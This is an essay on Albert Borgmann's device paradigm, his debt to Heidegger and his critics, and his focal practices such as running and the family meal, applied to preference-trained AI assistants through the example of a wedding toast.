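# Borgmann's device paradigm and AI assistants trained to satisfy preferences

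## Borgmann, Heidegger and the question about AI assistants

The philosopher Albert Borgmann (1937–2023) used the term "device paradigm" for a pattern he saw throughout modern technology. Engineers take something that used to involve skill, company and a particular place, identify the one result users want from it, and build a machine that delivers that result on demand while hiding its workings. His usual example is central heating, which provides warmth without a hearth. Borgmann developed the idea decades before computers could write decent prose on request. AI assistants now do this routinely, so they are an obvious case to test it on.

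Suppose a man has to give a toast at his sister's wedding. He tells an AI assistant the couple's names and how they met, and asks for something funny but warm. Seconds later he has a finished toast, which may well be better than anything he would have written.

Borgmann would probably have asked first what the assistant is for, rather than how good the toast is. In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, a chapter of his main book, he calls what a device is there for its commodity, which here is two minutes of text. He would then want to know what else writing a toast used to involve, and what happens to all that when an assistant supplies the text. The man might have called his mother to check a story. He would have had to work out what he thinks of the groom, and on Saturday he would have stood up nervous about sentences he had written himself.

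Borgmann never wrote about this case, so the question is an extrapolation. It has some basis in his work, because he lists celebrations of birth, marriage and death among the occasions where he finds the kind of engagement he cares about. The question is older than AI assistants, since people have long borrowed toasts from books and funnier friends. Many guests would prefer a good borrowed toast to a bad sincere one, but that doesn't answer the question.

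### From Freiburg to Montana

Borgmann grew up in Freiburg, Germany, and attended Martin Heidegger's lectures there in 1957, according to the University of Montana's memorial page, *Albert Borgmann*. The next year he worked his passage to New York as a dishwasher on a passenger ship. Brad East's *The Gift of Reality* (2024) quotes Borgmann's account of buying a bus ticket to Texas when he arrived. Borgmann asked for a return, thought about it, and changed it to a one-way.

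Borgmann returned to Germany for his doctorate, which he completed at Munich in 1964 under Max Müller, one of Heidegger's Catholic followers, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*. After short posts in Illinois and Hawaii, he joined the University of Montana in Missoula in 1970 and taught there until he retired in 2020. He died at home in Missoula on 7 May 2023. According to the family's obituary, Garden City Funeral Home's *Albert Borgmann* (2023), he played harmonica and guitar with his family and campaigned to protect the wilderness near his house. Both activities fit his philosophy, in which one of his favourite contrasts was between a musical instrument, which takes practice, and a stereo, which works at the flip of a switch.

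Borgmann's first essays, from 1966, were about Heidegger, and he later called them "studious and clumsy". He began to develop the device paradigm in a 1971 paper, "Technology and Reality", and set it out in full in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), which established his reputation. Later books dealt with simulated experience, the history of information, Christianity in a technological culture, and the ethics of the built environment. His last book, *Moral Cosmology*, came out after his death. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics largely ignored the late work.

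Borgmann wrote about artificial intelligence in papers of 1994 and 2000, but the systems he had in mind were nothing like a chatbot that writes toasts. He died about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so anyone who uses his theory to judge AI assistants is applying it to something he barely lived to see.

### What he took from Heidegger and what he changed

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger (1889–1976) accepts the common view that technology is a means to an end and a human activity, but he doesn't think it goes deep enough. He asks his reader to suppose that technology were "no mere means", and describes it instead as a way in which the world shows up for people. Modern people see things as stock to be ordered, kept ready and used up. They see a river as a supply of electricity and a forest as a supply of paper. Heidegger calls such stock "standing reserve",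 and he calls the outlook that turns everything into it "enframing" (in German, *Gestell*). In *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, he writes that enframing is "nothing technological, nothing on the order of a machine". It applies to people as well. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the example of people taking a holiday to recharge their batteries so that they can be more productive when they return.

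Borgmann credited Heidegger with having shown him the problem of technology, and he kept the thought that technology is more than a collection of tools. He defined it as the "characteristic way in which contemporary man takes up with reality". He departs from Heidegger in an endnote to the 1984 book, where he writes that Heidegger "never points out the peculiar technological diremption of means and ends", a diremption being a tearing apart. Borgmann doubts that anyone can cleanly separate how a thing comes about from what it is in most of life, but he thinks the two are cleanly separated in a device. The means can change completely while the end stays the same. In his example, a watch's spring, balance wheel and hands are replaced with a battery, a quartz crystal and a digital display, and the owner is not confused because it still tells the time. The means also become hidden and unfamiliar,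 while the end becomes prominent and easy to have. Borgmann calls the means "machinery" and the end "commodity".

Borgmann acknowledges that Heidegger mentioned the instability of machines. He guesses that Heidegger passed over the split between a device's machinery and the commodity it delivers because he was so intent on showing that technology as a whole is not an instrument. Borgmann's use of availability to characterize what devices deliver also builds on Heidegger, who had already made readiness for ordering a leading feature of the standing reserve.

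Still, the change matters a good deal for assessing a particular product. Heidegger's claim covers everything in the age alike, including the toast from the assistant, the toast the man types himself on a laptop, and the wedding venue that takes bookings online, so it can't distinguish one use of an assistant from another. With Borgmann's version, a person can check whether the workings are hidden, whether the result would look the same if someone replaced them overnight, and whether the user has anything left to do. A strict Heideggerian could object that a checklist is one more piece of ordering, and perhaps it is, but its questions can be answered.

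*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a Heideggerian paper on machine learning, shows a difference between Heidegger and Borgmann. It recommends treating AI as equipment rather than as a would-be mind, on the model of a hammer, which is at its best when its user stops noticing it. Borgmann gives a reason to ask why the user stops noticing. A carpenter stops noticing a hammer because she is skilled with it, whereas a householder doesn't notice the heating because it leaves her nothing to do. An assistant that writes a whole toast goes unnoticed in the way the heating does, so making it less noticeable in use would not bring back anything Borgmann thought worth keeping.

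### Neither fate nor a neutral tool

Borgmann rejected technological determinism, the idea that technology drives society by its own momentum whatever people choose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found determinism useful as a bold critique, but he wanted reform, which requires people who can choose. Heidegger wasn't a simple determinist either. In *The Question Concerning Technology* he denies that enframing happens "somewhere beyond all human doing", though he also denies that it happens decisively through human beings.

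Borgmann rejected instrumentalism, the view that technology is a neutral tool and everything depends on what people use it for, just as firmly. He did call it "unassailable" when applied to one case at a time. Turning on the television to follow a hurricane, for example, raises no philosophical problem. But he objected that judging cases one by one never amounts to judging a way of life. The same applies to the toast, since the man may have two jobs and a newborn, and the assistant may have saved his weekend. Nearly all such requests are acceptable when judged singly. Borgmann would have people look at the cumulative result, a family or a whole town in which nobody writes toasts or eulogies any more, and at the arrangements that make this the easy course.

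Critics have doubted that Borgmann avoided determinism, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two who did so in 2000. The pragmatist Larry Hickman noted that Borgmann's language often sounds determinist, and argued that he reduces each kind of device to one essential function, as if television could only entertain and not teach. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who stresses how social context shapes technology, found in Borgmann's work "the determinist premises of an earlier generation".

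Borgmann has a defence of his language. He opens his account of the paradigm by warning that talk of technology "making promises" is misleading, and says he keeps it because it is convenient. Hickman's complaint about single functions is harder to answer, and AI assistants strengthen it. The same program can write a man's toast and then drill him on his French verbs. A general verdict on "the assistant" will be wrong about one of these, so it makes more sense to judge uses, and whatever steers people towards one use over another.

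### The assistants and the documents that describe them

With an AI assistant, much of that steering happens in training. A preference-trained assistant begins as a language model, a very large neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This network can continue a passage in almost any style, but it is not yet much help, because it may follow a question with more questions. The developer therefore has the model produce several answers to the same request, and people, or another model in their place, pick the one they think better. The engineers then adjust the network to make answers of the preferred kind more likely, often using a second model, called a reward model, that learns to score answers as the judges would. After enough of this training, the assistant responds to a request for a toast by writing one that people tend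 to like. The judges compare only the texts, so they do not see the phone call to the mother.

A behaviour specification is a document in which the developer says how the assistant should act. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one. It is written in ordinary prose, like a staff handbook, and covers matters such as what the assistant should refuse, whose instructions take priority when they conflict, how frank it should be, and what counts as helping someone. Developers can use it to brief the people who compare answers and to instruct the models that judge in their place. The assistant's behaviour results from training, so it can differ from what the developer intended. But in writing the specification, the developer has to say what "helpful" means beyond which answer wins a comparison.

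This raises the questions of whether such assistants fit the device paradigm and what a test based on focal practices would add to the definition of helpfulness in those documents. Borgmann uses "focal practices" to mean the regular and usually shared activities that people centre their lives on.

Even if AI assistants fit the device paradigm, that would not settle whether they are helpful. Borgmann did not want to abolish devices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as wanting to cut the paradigm back, and it distinguishes bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as cooking a meal for friends. Calling an assistant a device is therefore not yet a criticism. Someone still has to say whether writing a toast is a good or bad burden, and for whom. The request alone may not show this, because a manager's request for forty routine status reports looks much like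 a brother's request for one toast.

Few published works seem to apply Borgmann's device paradigm to AI assistants, and those that do seem recent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists applications to satellite navigation in Inuit communities, nursing, hunting, fast food and the smartphone, but none to AI assistants. The teacher Josh Brake made an early attempt in his essay *Degenerative AI*, written just after OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024. He calls AI "the quintessential device", mostly because of OpenAI's stated ambition to build artificial general intelligence, which he reads as a technology to overtake all the others. The label therefore rests more on what the company hopes for than on what its assistant does with a given request.

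*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) makes the narrower argument that typing was partway between a thing and a device, a skill that still had some qualities of a focal practice, and that AI is the last step in its becoming a device. The paper uses Borgmann's terms a little loosely, defining a thing as a focal practice, whereas for Borgmann the practice is people's regular devotion to a thing.

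The closest match to the wedding toast comes from Greg Rosauer's *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations*, an essay in the journal Theological Librarianship (2026). A parent asks a chatbot for a ten-minute bedtime story and gets a decent one, along with a few minutes to do a chore. Rosauer argues that a child who asks a parent for a story also gets time with the parent, whereas the chatbot supplies only the story. He classifies relations with technology rather than technologies themselves, so a car can be an instrument to the mechanic who restored it and a device to nearly everyone else. This partly answers Hickman's objection. Rosauer grants that parent and child could invent stories together with the chatbot but doubts that the technology encourages this, and he offers no evidence about what families do with it. Neither he nor Brake discusses training on preferences or the documents in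 which developers define help.

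## Things, devices and commodities

Borgmann used the word "device" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. For him, a central heating plant is a device and a wood-burning stove is not, though people buy both to keep warm. He explains the difference in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, reprinted in the journal Humanum, and much of his later writing on technology relies on it.

### Warmth in Montana

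Borgmann starts from the hopes that technology would free people from toil and enrich their lives. In his account, the idea of availability combines these two hopes. A good is available when people can have it without taking on a burden, and he describes such a good as having become "instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe, and easy". He then asks how well warmth in Montana a hundred years earlier (the book came out in 1984) would have met each of these conditions.

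Warmth from a wood stove wasn't instantaneous, because somebody had to light the fire in the morning, and before that somebody had to fell trees, saw and split the logs, and haul and stack the wood. It wasn't ubiquitous either. Some rooms had no heat, the rest were heated unevenly, and people were cold in sleighs, on the boardwalks and in many of the shops. A stove could burn a child or set the house alight, so warmth wasn't entirely safe. It also wasn't easy, because a fire needs work, some skill and constant attention. With central heating, a householder turns a dial and every room warms up, and nobody in the house needs to know how to lay a fire. The danger is much smaller, though faulty furnaces still poison people now and then.

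Borgmann knows that most people see the change from the wood stove to a coal-fired central plant, and then to natural gas and forced air, as steady improvement. He introduces the idea of a thing to show what this view leaves out. A thing, in his sense, is an object inseparable from its setting, which he calls its "world", and from people's skilled, bodily and social dealings with it, which he calls "engagement". Software companies use "engagement" differently, to mean time spent on a product.

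Because a thing comes with all this attached, it always supplies more than one good. The stove supplied warmth, but it also gave the house a centre where the family gathered to work and rest. It was cold in the morning, and the day began as its heat spread. In Borgmann's account, the mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood. The family felt the seasons through these jobs, and the parents used them to teach skills. Borgmann thinks such skills form character. He thinks they also connect people whose skills differ, since someone who can't make a barrel may still know the cooper, use his barrels and watch him work.

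Borgmann writes that a central heating plant "procures mere warmth and disburdens us of all other elements". Disburdenment is the removal of demands on skill, strength and attention. The machinery seems to take over only some of the other elements, though he says it takes over them all. The gas main replaces the father's wood-cutting and the children's carrying. The thermostat replaces the mother's watching, and a technician who visits once a year has the skill that nobody in the house now needs. But nothing in the system replaced the stove as the centre of the house. The family can now sit in five warm rooms, so its members need some other reason to spend the evening together, and they may not find one.

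A device is an object or procedure that delivers one good and relieves the user of everything else involved in the thing it replaces. The good is the commodity, whether or not anyone sells it, and the machinery is the part that produces it. To tell them apart, Borgmann asks what the device is for, such as communication for a telephone or music for a stereo. The properties that answer this question make up the commodity and stay fairly constant, while engineers keep changing the rest to make the commodity more available. Every device therefore has equivalents that do the same job but may be built very differently. Borgmann calls the test tentative and admits that the terms are ambiguous at first.

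The pattern extends beyond appliances. In *How Technology Co-opted the Good*, a review of the 1984 book, Stephen Talbott (1998) highlights Borgmann's remarks on insurance. Neighbours used to have uncertain and sometimes unpleasant obligations to one another in times of trouble. An insurance policy replaces these with a cash payment that ends all further obligation, and its machinery consists of contracts, laws and offices. Wine can follow the same pattern. When a producer blends grapes from many places to get a uniform taste, the wine no longer has any connection to a particular hillside or a wet summer.

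### Means and ends

Borgmann criticized Heidegger for missing how cleanly a device separates means from end. More often the two overlap, as in Talbott's example of a practising musician, who is preparing to perform and may already be enjoying the music.

A device's means can be separated from its end, so engineers can replace the means and leave the end alone, as they did with the watch. Borgmann uses television to show how far this can go. The first sets were bulky boxes with a fuzzy black-and-white picture on a screen shaped like a bull's-eye. Transistors replaced the tubes, and silicon chips replaced the transistors. Cables and satellites were added to the broadcast masts, and recordings on tape and disc let people watch a programme later. Although these were new machines to an engineer, viewers saw the same television getting better and, above all, easier to have, in more rooms and at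 more hours. Borgmann described the limit of this development as a set the size of a matchbox with a picture as large and as fine as anyone liked, and phones that stream films are part of the way there.

The watch also shows how the means become unfamiliar while the end becomes easier to obtain. Talbott reports a thought experiment from the book in which someone hands a spring-driven watch to Bacon, Descartes or Newton. They would soon work out how it ran. Given a digital watch, they would need graduate study in logic, mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering to understand it, but they would learn to use it faster than the spring-driven one.

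Borgmann rejects the common defence of technology that machinery is only a means and so will serve any end people choose. He replies, in a line Talbott quotes, that "the rise of mere means is a revolutionary event", because it changes what people count as an end. Once a device can produce music with no players in the room, people can come to think of music as the sound alone, and of an evening spent playing with friends as a slow way of getting it.

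Borgmann gives the example of tourists who cross Glacier Park in an air-conditioned motor home with coffee and soft music. If asked whether they had been to the park, they would say yes. He thinks they got no more from it than they would have from a good film watched in suburban Chicago. That is harsh, since they did see the mountains and some of them may return to hike, but his doubt about their answer is understandable.

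### Servants and a wheelwright's shop

For Borgmann, hiding the machinery and relieving the user are part of the same process. Machinery that people notice burdens them, because they have to feed it, clean it or at least walk round it. When engineers remove the burdens people find tiresome, they remove the noticeable parts too. He writes that a commodity is fully available only when someone can enjoy it as "a mere end, unencumbered by means".

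Borgmann argues that even a feudal lord, who didn't chop his own wood, was never completely free of the burden of heating his house, because he and his lady had to reckon with the moods, insubordination and frailty of their servants. A furnace can break down, but it has no moods and can't disobey. It also gives its owner an anonymity that servants couldn't, since the owner need not know anyone whose work keeps the house warm. Borgmann is describing the household from the masters' point of view. For the servants who carried the wood, the main benefit of the furnace may have been that it ended this arrangement.

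Borgmann uses the work of George Sturt, the last of a line of English wheelwrights, to show what anonymity replaced. In his 1923 memoir *The Wheelwright's Shop*, Sturt describes going into the woods in winter to find timber and looking for trees whose natural curves would suit a shaft or a wagon head years later. The soil of a farm, the slope of a hill, the customer's temper and the strength of his horses all affected the shape of a wagon, often to a sixteenth of an inch. Sturt built wagons to last a lifetime, repaired them when they broke, and set prices by custom without working out his costs. Someone who knew the district could presumably have guessed which farm one of his dung-carts came from, but could not have done the same with a furnace. This connection between an object and its surroundings is a large part of what Borgmann means by a thing's world.

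The First World War sped up the end of all this. Contractors felled trees at the wrong time of year and nobody seasoned the wood. Sturt bought modern machines and took on a partner who could supervise them. He found the work "less interesting to the workman, although far more sure in its results". Wages rose until an ordinary workman earned more than Sturt had once made as an employer, but he thought no wage could restore the satisfaction of handling iron and timber all day.

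Borgmann relies heavily on one book, George Sturt's *The Wheelwright's Shop*, which is an owner's recollection. He cites it for the "kindly feeling" between employer and employed, but without testimony from the workers. Sturt is more careful than Borgmann on this point, writing that his men were still his friends "as I fancied". Sturt's evidence about timber and hills is much better than his evidence about the men, and it is enough to show that a wagon could have a world in Borgmann's sense.

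### Two objections that Borgmann raises himself

Borgmann gives reasons to doubt that better teaching of science and engineering would make devices less opaque. He answers the familiar complaint that nobody repairs anything any more by pointing out that makers have often left nothing to repair. People throw away paper napkins and ballpoint pens, and stainless steel cutlery needs no polishing. The circuits in a microcomputer are too small for anyone to mend, and the theory behind them is so complicated and changes so quickly that only a handful of people know it in detail.

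By around 1980, magazines had begun to call computers "friendly", meaning easy to operate. Borgmann took the word as a sign of how wide the gap had become between a function anyone can use and machinery almost no one understands. He thought that many professional programmers, perhaps most, didn't understand the machinery either.

Borgmann concedes that education would make much of the machinery intelligible, but he doubts that it would turn devices back into things. Educated owners would understand the machinery only intellectually, because they still couldn't care for it, mend it or grow skilled in handling it. It would also stay anonymous, since a circuit does not reveal its designer's character or the region it came from. This argument is stronger for a microchip than for a boiler. A householder who learns to bleed the radiators and replace a worn part is using her hands, and she probably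 knows her house better for it. But manufacturers have designed most of what she owns to leave less room for this kind of work.

The other objection is that people deal with the machinery of devices every day at work, since somebody has to make and run it. Borgmann responds briefly at the end of the chapter. He says everyone understands that enjoying ends depends on some attention to means, and that ends come without means only in magic. But he argues that labour does not generally make the machinery familiar, because the device paradigm has transformed labour too.

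Borgmann asserts this more than he argues for it, though Talbott supplies some of the missing argument. In the book, Borgmann treats the modern division between labour and leisure as a larger version of the split between machinery and commodity. Work becomes a mere means of production, and people look for what they value in their leisure. His closest thing to a worked example is Sturt's workmen, who went from being wheelwrights to being machine hands.

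Borgmann later conceded in *The Moral Complexion of Consumption* (2000), an essay for consumer researchers, that the world of labour, though deeply marked by the device paradigm, "continues to require and reward skill". This is plainly true of surgeons and electricians. His argument therefore applies most directly to leisure, and he says in the same essay that most people regard their free time as the part of life that is truly their own.

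### What counts as a commodity

The word "commodity" normally means something for sale, but it has a further meaning in Marx. Borgmann compares his own use with Marx's in an endnote. He says both use the word for a new and ultimately harmful change in some traditional part of life. For Marx, the harm comes when social relations, especially workers' labour, become something to be traded, which capitalists then wrongfully take and use against the workers. Borgmann thinks the crucial change in the modern order is instead the splitting of life into machinery and commodity. He concedes that commodities in his sense can be bought and sold, but their main feature is that they are commodious, ready for comfortable consumption. The two diagnoses call for different remedies, since a workers' takeover of the gas company would address much of Marx's complaint but not Borgmann's.

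Borgmann eventually distinguished economic from moral commodification. Economic commodification brings something into the market. Moral commodification, which Borgmann (2010) defined in *Reality and technology*, separates something from the period, place and community in which people were engaged with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with food. Produce at a farmers' market is an economic commodity because it is for sale, but it keeps its ties to local land and to the people who meet there. A drive-through hamburger is a commodity in both senses, since the customer can't tell where the beef came from or how anyone prepared it. Moral commodification can also happen without a sale, as when friends copy a recording for one another for free and hear the music without the players or the occasion.

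### Burdens he was glad to lose

Borgmann wanted to cut devices back, not abolish them, and he praised some of them highly. According to Talbott, he calls it the glory of technology that it relieves people of dangerous, injurious and back-breaking work. He grants that if the purpose of carrying water is simply to have water, plumbing is vastly better than a well. But he points out that Rebecca, in the Old Testament, came back from the well with water, companionship, the news of the village and a fiancé. He wants people to notice that they lost the well as a meeting place and to think about what could replace it.

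The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the same view, in which Borgmann divides technology into two phases. The constructive phase, from roughly 1850 to 1950, supplied fundamentals such as clean water, sanitation and protection from cold. He calls the present phase "commodious" or, more critically, "degenerative", because its aims have become more and more frivolous, as in the step from clean water to flavoured water in portable plastic bottles. The dates are loose, since the measles vaccine arrived in 1963 and many villages still lack clean water, so the phases describe particular uses of technology better than they describe decades.

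In his 2000 essay, Borgmann says most clearly what he accepts. He writes that people should accept, and even improve, safety, ease, ubiquity and instantaneity in health, transport and utilities. He had used these same four features to define availability, so calling something available is not in itself a criticism. He imagines a city that supplied clean water through four public taps on each block, which would have kept some of the old effort of fetching it, but he doesn't recommend this. He thinks people should accept even consumption, within limits, "appreciatively and cheerfully".

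In that essay, Borgmann worries about what happens when relief from burdens fills a person's free time. A driver who has just bought a car with air conditioning is delighted to be rid of dust and sweat, but once she forgets the dust, she no longer delights in the cool air. Borgmann calls such pleasures parasitic, because they depend on the contrast with a burden and fade as the memory of it fades. He says the gains in safety, ease and time bring an obligation to keep a central place in life for engagement with focal things, meaning things that people gather around and care for. He says a life of consumption is no crime or sin, but he thinks it leaves people weaker in body and mind.

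### The charge of essentialism

Critics most often object that Borgmann fits too much into one pattern. Philosophers call this essentialism, explaining something that varies a great deal by a few fixed traits. Hickman, for example, objects that television can teach as well as entertain. Feenberg makes the charge at greater length in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* and extends it to Heidegger and the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas. He grants that Borgmann would accept many devices as advances, and he finds the account of fast food and the family dinner usefully concrete. But he can't tell whether Borgmann objects to modern attitudes or to the technology itself. If it is the technology, Feenberg says, the criticism is too broad to show designers how to do better.

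Feenberg's best evidence concerns computer networks. In 1992 Borgmann argued that people who meet over a network become disposable experiences for one another, to be turned on and off like a tap. Feenberg replies that engineers built the French Teletel system and the Internet to distribute data, and users converted them into places to talk.

He had also studied an online discussion group for people with ALS, a paralysing and fatal nerve disease, on the Prodigy service in 1995. About 500 patients and carers read the messages, and a few dozen took an active part. They wrote frankly about dependency, sex and dying, which Feenberg thinks may have been because they had no other connection with each other. They also drew up a list of priorities to present to the ALS Society of America. This group is hard to reconcile with a theory in which networks make people disposable to each other, since many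 of its members could hardly have met any other way.

Achterhuis (2002), in *Borgmann, Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn*, makes a related criticism without using the word essentialism. He thinks the device paradigm serves the same purpose that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* served for earlier critics such as Lewis Mumford. The critic decides in advance that modern people live in a gilded cage, and then no survey can change his mind. Achterhuis's main example is happiness. Borgmann had claimed that people in technologically advanced countries are no happier than others. When his colleague Gordon Brittan challenged the claim with survey research, Borgmann seemed to yield but left his theory unchanged. Achterhuis says he can't think of one empirical finding that might falsify it.

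In *Response to My Readers*, Borgmann (2002) wrote that his theory would suffer "significant damage" if technological progress turned out to raise people's professed happiness. He maintained that the gains in happiness shrink as countries grow richer and finally stop, but economists have since disputed this.

Borgmann basically agreed with his critics on the broader charge. He had already written in his 1984 book that technology can produce instruments as well as devices. An instrument calls for skill and brings people into closer contact with the world. His examples are skis and racing bicycles. They depend on modern manufacture, but they don't deliver engagement the way a furnace delivers heat, because the skier still has to deal with the slope and the snow.

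According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borgmann came to describe thing and device as the two ends of a continuum. He chose the hearth and the heating plant as extreme cases for clarity, and between them lie what he called "intricate and interesting intermediates". He had mentioned a few in 2000, among them the sports car, which can test a driver, and the electric guitar, which can provoke virtuoso playing. A CD player is near the device end. He thought it would be silly to try to master one, because it offers too little variety and resistance for an expert to stand out from an average user.

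*Devices of Engagement*, Peter-Paul Verbeek's contribution to the same 2002 symposium, defends Borgmann against the charge of essentialism, although Verbeek has his own objections to the theory. Verbeek notes that Borgmann starts from concrete objects and looks for a pattern in how people live with them, whereas Heidegger looked for the conditions that make technology possible. Because Borgmann describes a pattern, his account can allow for exceptions.

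It is hard to say how many exceptions the device paradigm can have. Borgmann complains that philosophers treat a claim like a balloon, which one pinprick will burst, when claims about a society are more like logs, which take several wedges to split. He imagines answering a Dutch visitor who criticises the United States for giving too little foreign aid by producing the cancelled cheques of three friends who give generously to Oxfam. The cheques are real, but they don't answer the criticism. Borgmann aims this argument at Verbeek and Achterhuis, but it also applies to Feenberg's example of patients in an online discussion group, since one admirable group doesn't show what most people do online. Borgmann admitted that in 2002 it was too early to know how people would typically use information technology.

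The continuum reply answers Hickman well enough, since a television can be close to the device end in one house and some way from it in another. But it revives Achterhuis's worry in a new form, because a defender can now reclassify any awkward case as an instrument or an intermediate. The theory keeps some content only if it also includes a claim about which way products tend to move along the continuum. Borgmann makes such a claim, holding that commodities generally become easier and safer to have, and so more "skill-repellent". Someone could test this against fifty years of cameras or cars and find him wrong about one of them. Feenberg's networks, which started as a way to deliver data and became a way to hold conversations, seem to have moved in the other direction.

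Borgmann never supplied a scale for the continuum, so reasonable people could place the same object at different points. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought an object's place depends on both the user's intention and the practices the object has displaced. By that standard, a microwave oven is nearer the device end in a house where it has replaced cooking than in one where people use it to reheat leftovers.

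## Focal things and practices

The device paradigm describes what devices take away, but it can't show by itself which losses matter. Replacing cooking with a microwave, for example, is a loss to a household only if the cooking was worth keeping. Borgmann introduced the terms "focal thing" and "focal practice" in his 1984 book to make this distinction, and he was still using the idea in his last book.

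### From the hearth to the guitar

*Focus* is Latin for "hearth". The blog post *The Year of Focal Practices* (2023), which summarises Borgmann's chapters on the subject, explains that the fireplace was the centre of a Roman household both literally and figuratively. In English the word came to be used in optics, where focusing an image makes it sharp. Borgmann intended both senses. A focal thing gathers people around it, as a hearth did, and makes clear to them what is important in their lives.

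In the interview *Prime time* (2003), Borgmann told the pastor David Wood that a focal thing has "a commanding presence", engages a person's body and mind, and engages that person with others. A focal practice results from committed engagement with the thing. For example, a guitar is a focal thing, and learning to play it is a focal practice that brings the player into a musical tradition and a community of musicians. He pairs wilderness with hiking, trout with fly fishing and, as a Catholic, the bread and cup with the Eucharist.

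Commitment to a focal thing matters as much as the thing itself. Borgmann says people commit themselves to it "come hell or high water", so it doesn't depend on how they feel that day. A man who picks up his guitar twice a year therefore owns a focal thing but has no focal practice. Borgmann thinks sharing the commitment helps, since one person can make up for the other's weak moments.

Most focal things today are modest, scattered and easy to overlook. The Danish psychologist Jesper Aagaard (2024), in *Nemt, bekvemt og meningsløst* ("Easy, convenient and meaningless"), contrasts them with the Greek temple and the medieval cathedral, which gave whole societies a centre.

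The line between focal things and focal practices is blurry. In his 2000 essay on consumption, Borgmann counted the food and its setting as the focal things, and the cooking, gathering, serving, eating and talking as the practices. In 2003 he told Wood that the meal was the thing and its preparation the practice. Aagaard reports the philosopher Lawrence Haworth's complaint about this, then treats the terms as synonyms because each presupposes the other. Exactly where the line falls matters little, as long as the people involved are attending to something outside themselves that they can get wrong.

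### Running and the culture of the table

Running was one of Borgmann's two main examples of a focal practice. A runner usually finishes where she started, so a faster way of getting there would be no use to her. A taxi could take her around the same course, and a drug might give her the same figure, but she would not have run in either case.

In the 2000 essay, Borgmann says the pleasure of a hard run is mixed with strain. People now want lean and healthy bodies without the running, just as they want gourmet meals without the bother of cooking. A run also joins mind and body, since a runner judges a hill partly with her legs. It connects her to a place too, because much of what she has to do depends on the hill, the wind and the mud. On a treadmill she would still exert herself, but she would lose most of that connection.

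Running connects a person with other people only loosely, since many people run alone. The meal at home, which Borgmann calls the "culture of the table", does this much better. Somebody has to cook, and somebody has to get everyone to sit down. Aagaard quotes a passage from the 1984 book in which the great meal of the day gathers the scattered family around the table, and the most delicious things nature has produced on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Borgmann thought such meals require and teach virtues, including patience, friendship and dedication.

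He contrasts this with children who eat a refrigerated, microwaved meal on their laps in front of the television. He thinks it would be "tedious and faintly ridiculous" for a parent to try to deepen their appreciation by explaining industrial agriculture and microwave physics. The explanation would be true, but the children could not act on it, whereas parents who cook can let a child help, for example by chopping an onion.

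Borgmann thought practices like these affect people well beyond the hour they take. He called this the principle of symmetry, which holds that the quality of people's lives and of their surroundings tend towards the same level. A blacksmith needed strength and skill to make an axe, and so did the woodsman who used it. On this view, people will become less capable if their surroundings require less of them. Borgmann's main evidence in 2000 was that more than half of Americans were overweight, which he attributed to food being available without limits or effort. Obesity has many causes, including poverty, so it is weak evidence for a general law, but the narrower claim that unused skills fade is hard to dispute.

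### The focal affirmations

Borgmann came closest to a test with what he called the focal affirmations, which he connected with the Greek word *kairos*, the right time or moment of grace. Someone in the middle of a focal practice can say that there is no place they would rather be, no one they would rather be with and nothing they would rather do. His 2000 essay has these three affirmations, and his last book adds a fourth, "And this I will remember well."

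The fourth affirmation makes the test much stricter. A gambler absorbed in a slot machine may sincerely want to be nowhere else, but may have forgotten the whole evening by the weekend. Some things that Borgmann distrusted still pass, since four friends watching a cup final on television could make all four affirmations. The test also excludes some things he valued, such as learning an instrument, because a child in her first year of violin lessons would probably rather be somewhere else.

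Borgmann responds to the violin example by saying that practices have bad days. He told Wood that a meal will sometimes be "a chore from start to finish", and that this doesn't call an established practice into question. The affirmations are therefore a better test of a practice over months or years than of a single evening. They also depend on people being honest about what they would rather have been doing, and families at dinner are not always honest about that.

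Borgmann denied that focality is a feeling, although the affirmations seem to make it one because they report how someone feels. Three of them mention something outside the speaker (a place, other people or an activity), so a person can have the right feelings and still be mistaken about where she is or whom she is with.

### The runner and the simulator

His argument that focality is not a state of mind uses the device paradigm against the opposite view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in a sentence or two. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

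1. Suppose that a run or a shared meal is valuable only for the state of mind it produces.
2. Then the run is a means to that state, and anything else that produced the same state would be just as valuable.
3. Devices are very good at delivering a given result faster, more easily, more safely and in more places.
4. So a device that produced the runner's state of mind would be better than running, since she would get the same good with less trouble.
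5. But a person who swapped running for such a device would lose much of what was good about it.
6. So the value of running is not only the state of mind it produces.

The encyclopedia mentions pornography as an existing device built on the assumption that a sensation is all that matters. Borgmann's fullest case is imaginary. In *Crossing the Postmodern Divide* (1992), a woman who loves running in the mountains near her house is offered a job elsewhere. Her new employer offers a gym membership to make up for the mountains, which it plainly wouldn't. If the employer could instead offer a perfect running simulator, with her favourite paths, the smell of the pines and fresh air on her face, she would find it as captivating and exhilarating as the real thing.

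Borgmann calls this kind of artificial experience "hyperreality" and gives it three features. It is brilliant, meaning it fills the senses and shuts out anything that would disturb the user, such as lag in a video game. It is rich, because there is no limit to what it might offer. It is pliable, because it responds to the user's wishes, unlike a mountain. He accepted that nobody had built a fully brilliant version and that the existing ones served only the eyes and ears.

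Borgmann argues that the perfect simulator would still differ from the mountain in two ways. It is disposable, since the runner can call it up and drop it whenever she likes, or switch to a rainforest or an Olympic stadium. It is also discontinuous with the rest of her life. She doesn't drive to the trailhead, unpack her gear or put up with the weather, so the run requires no commitment. Both differences rest on his view that experience is an encounter of a "person with the world" and not a sum of sensations.

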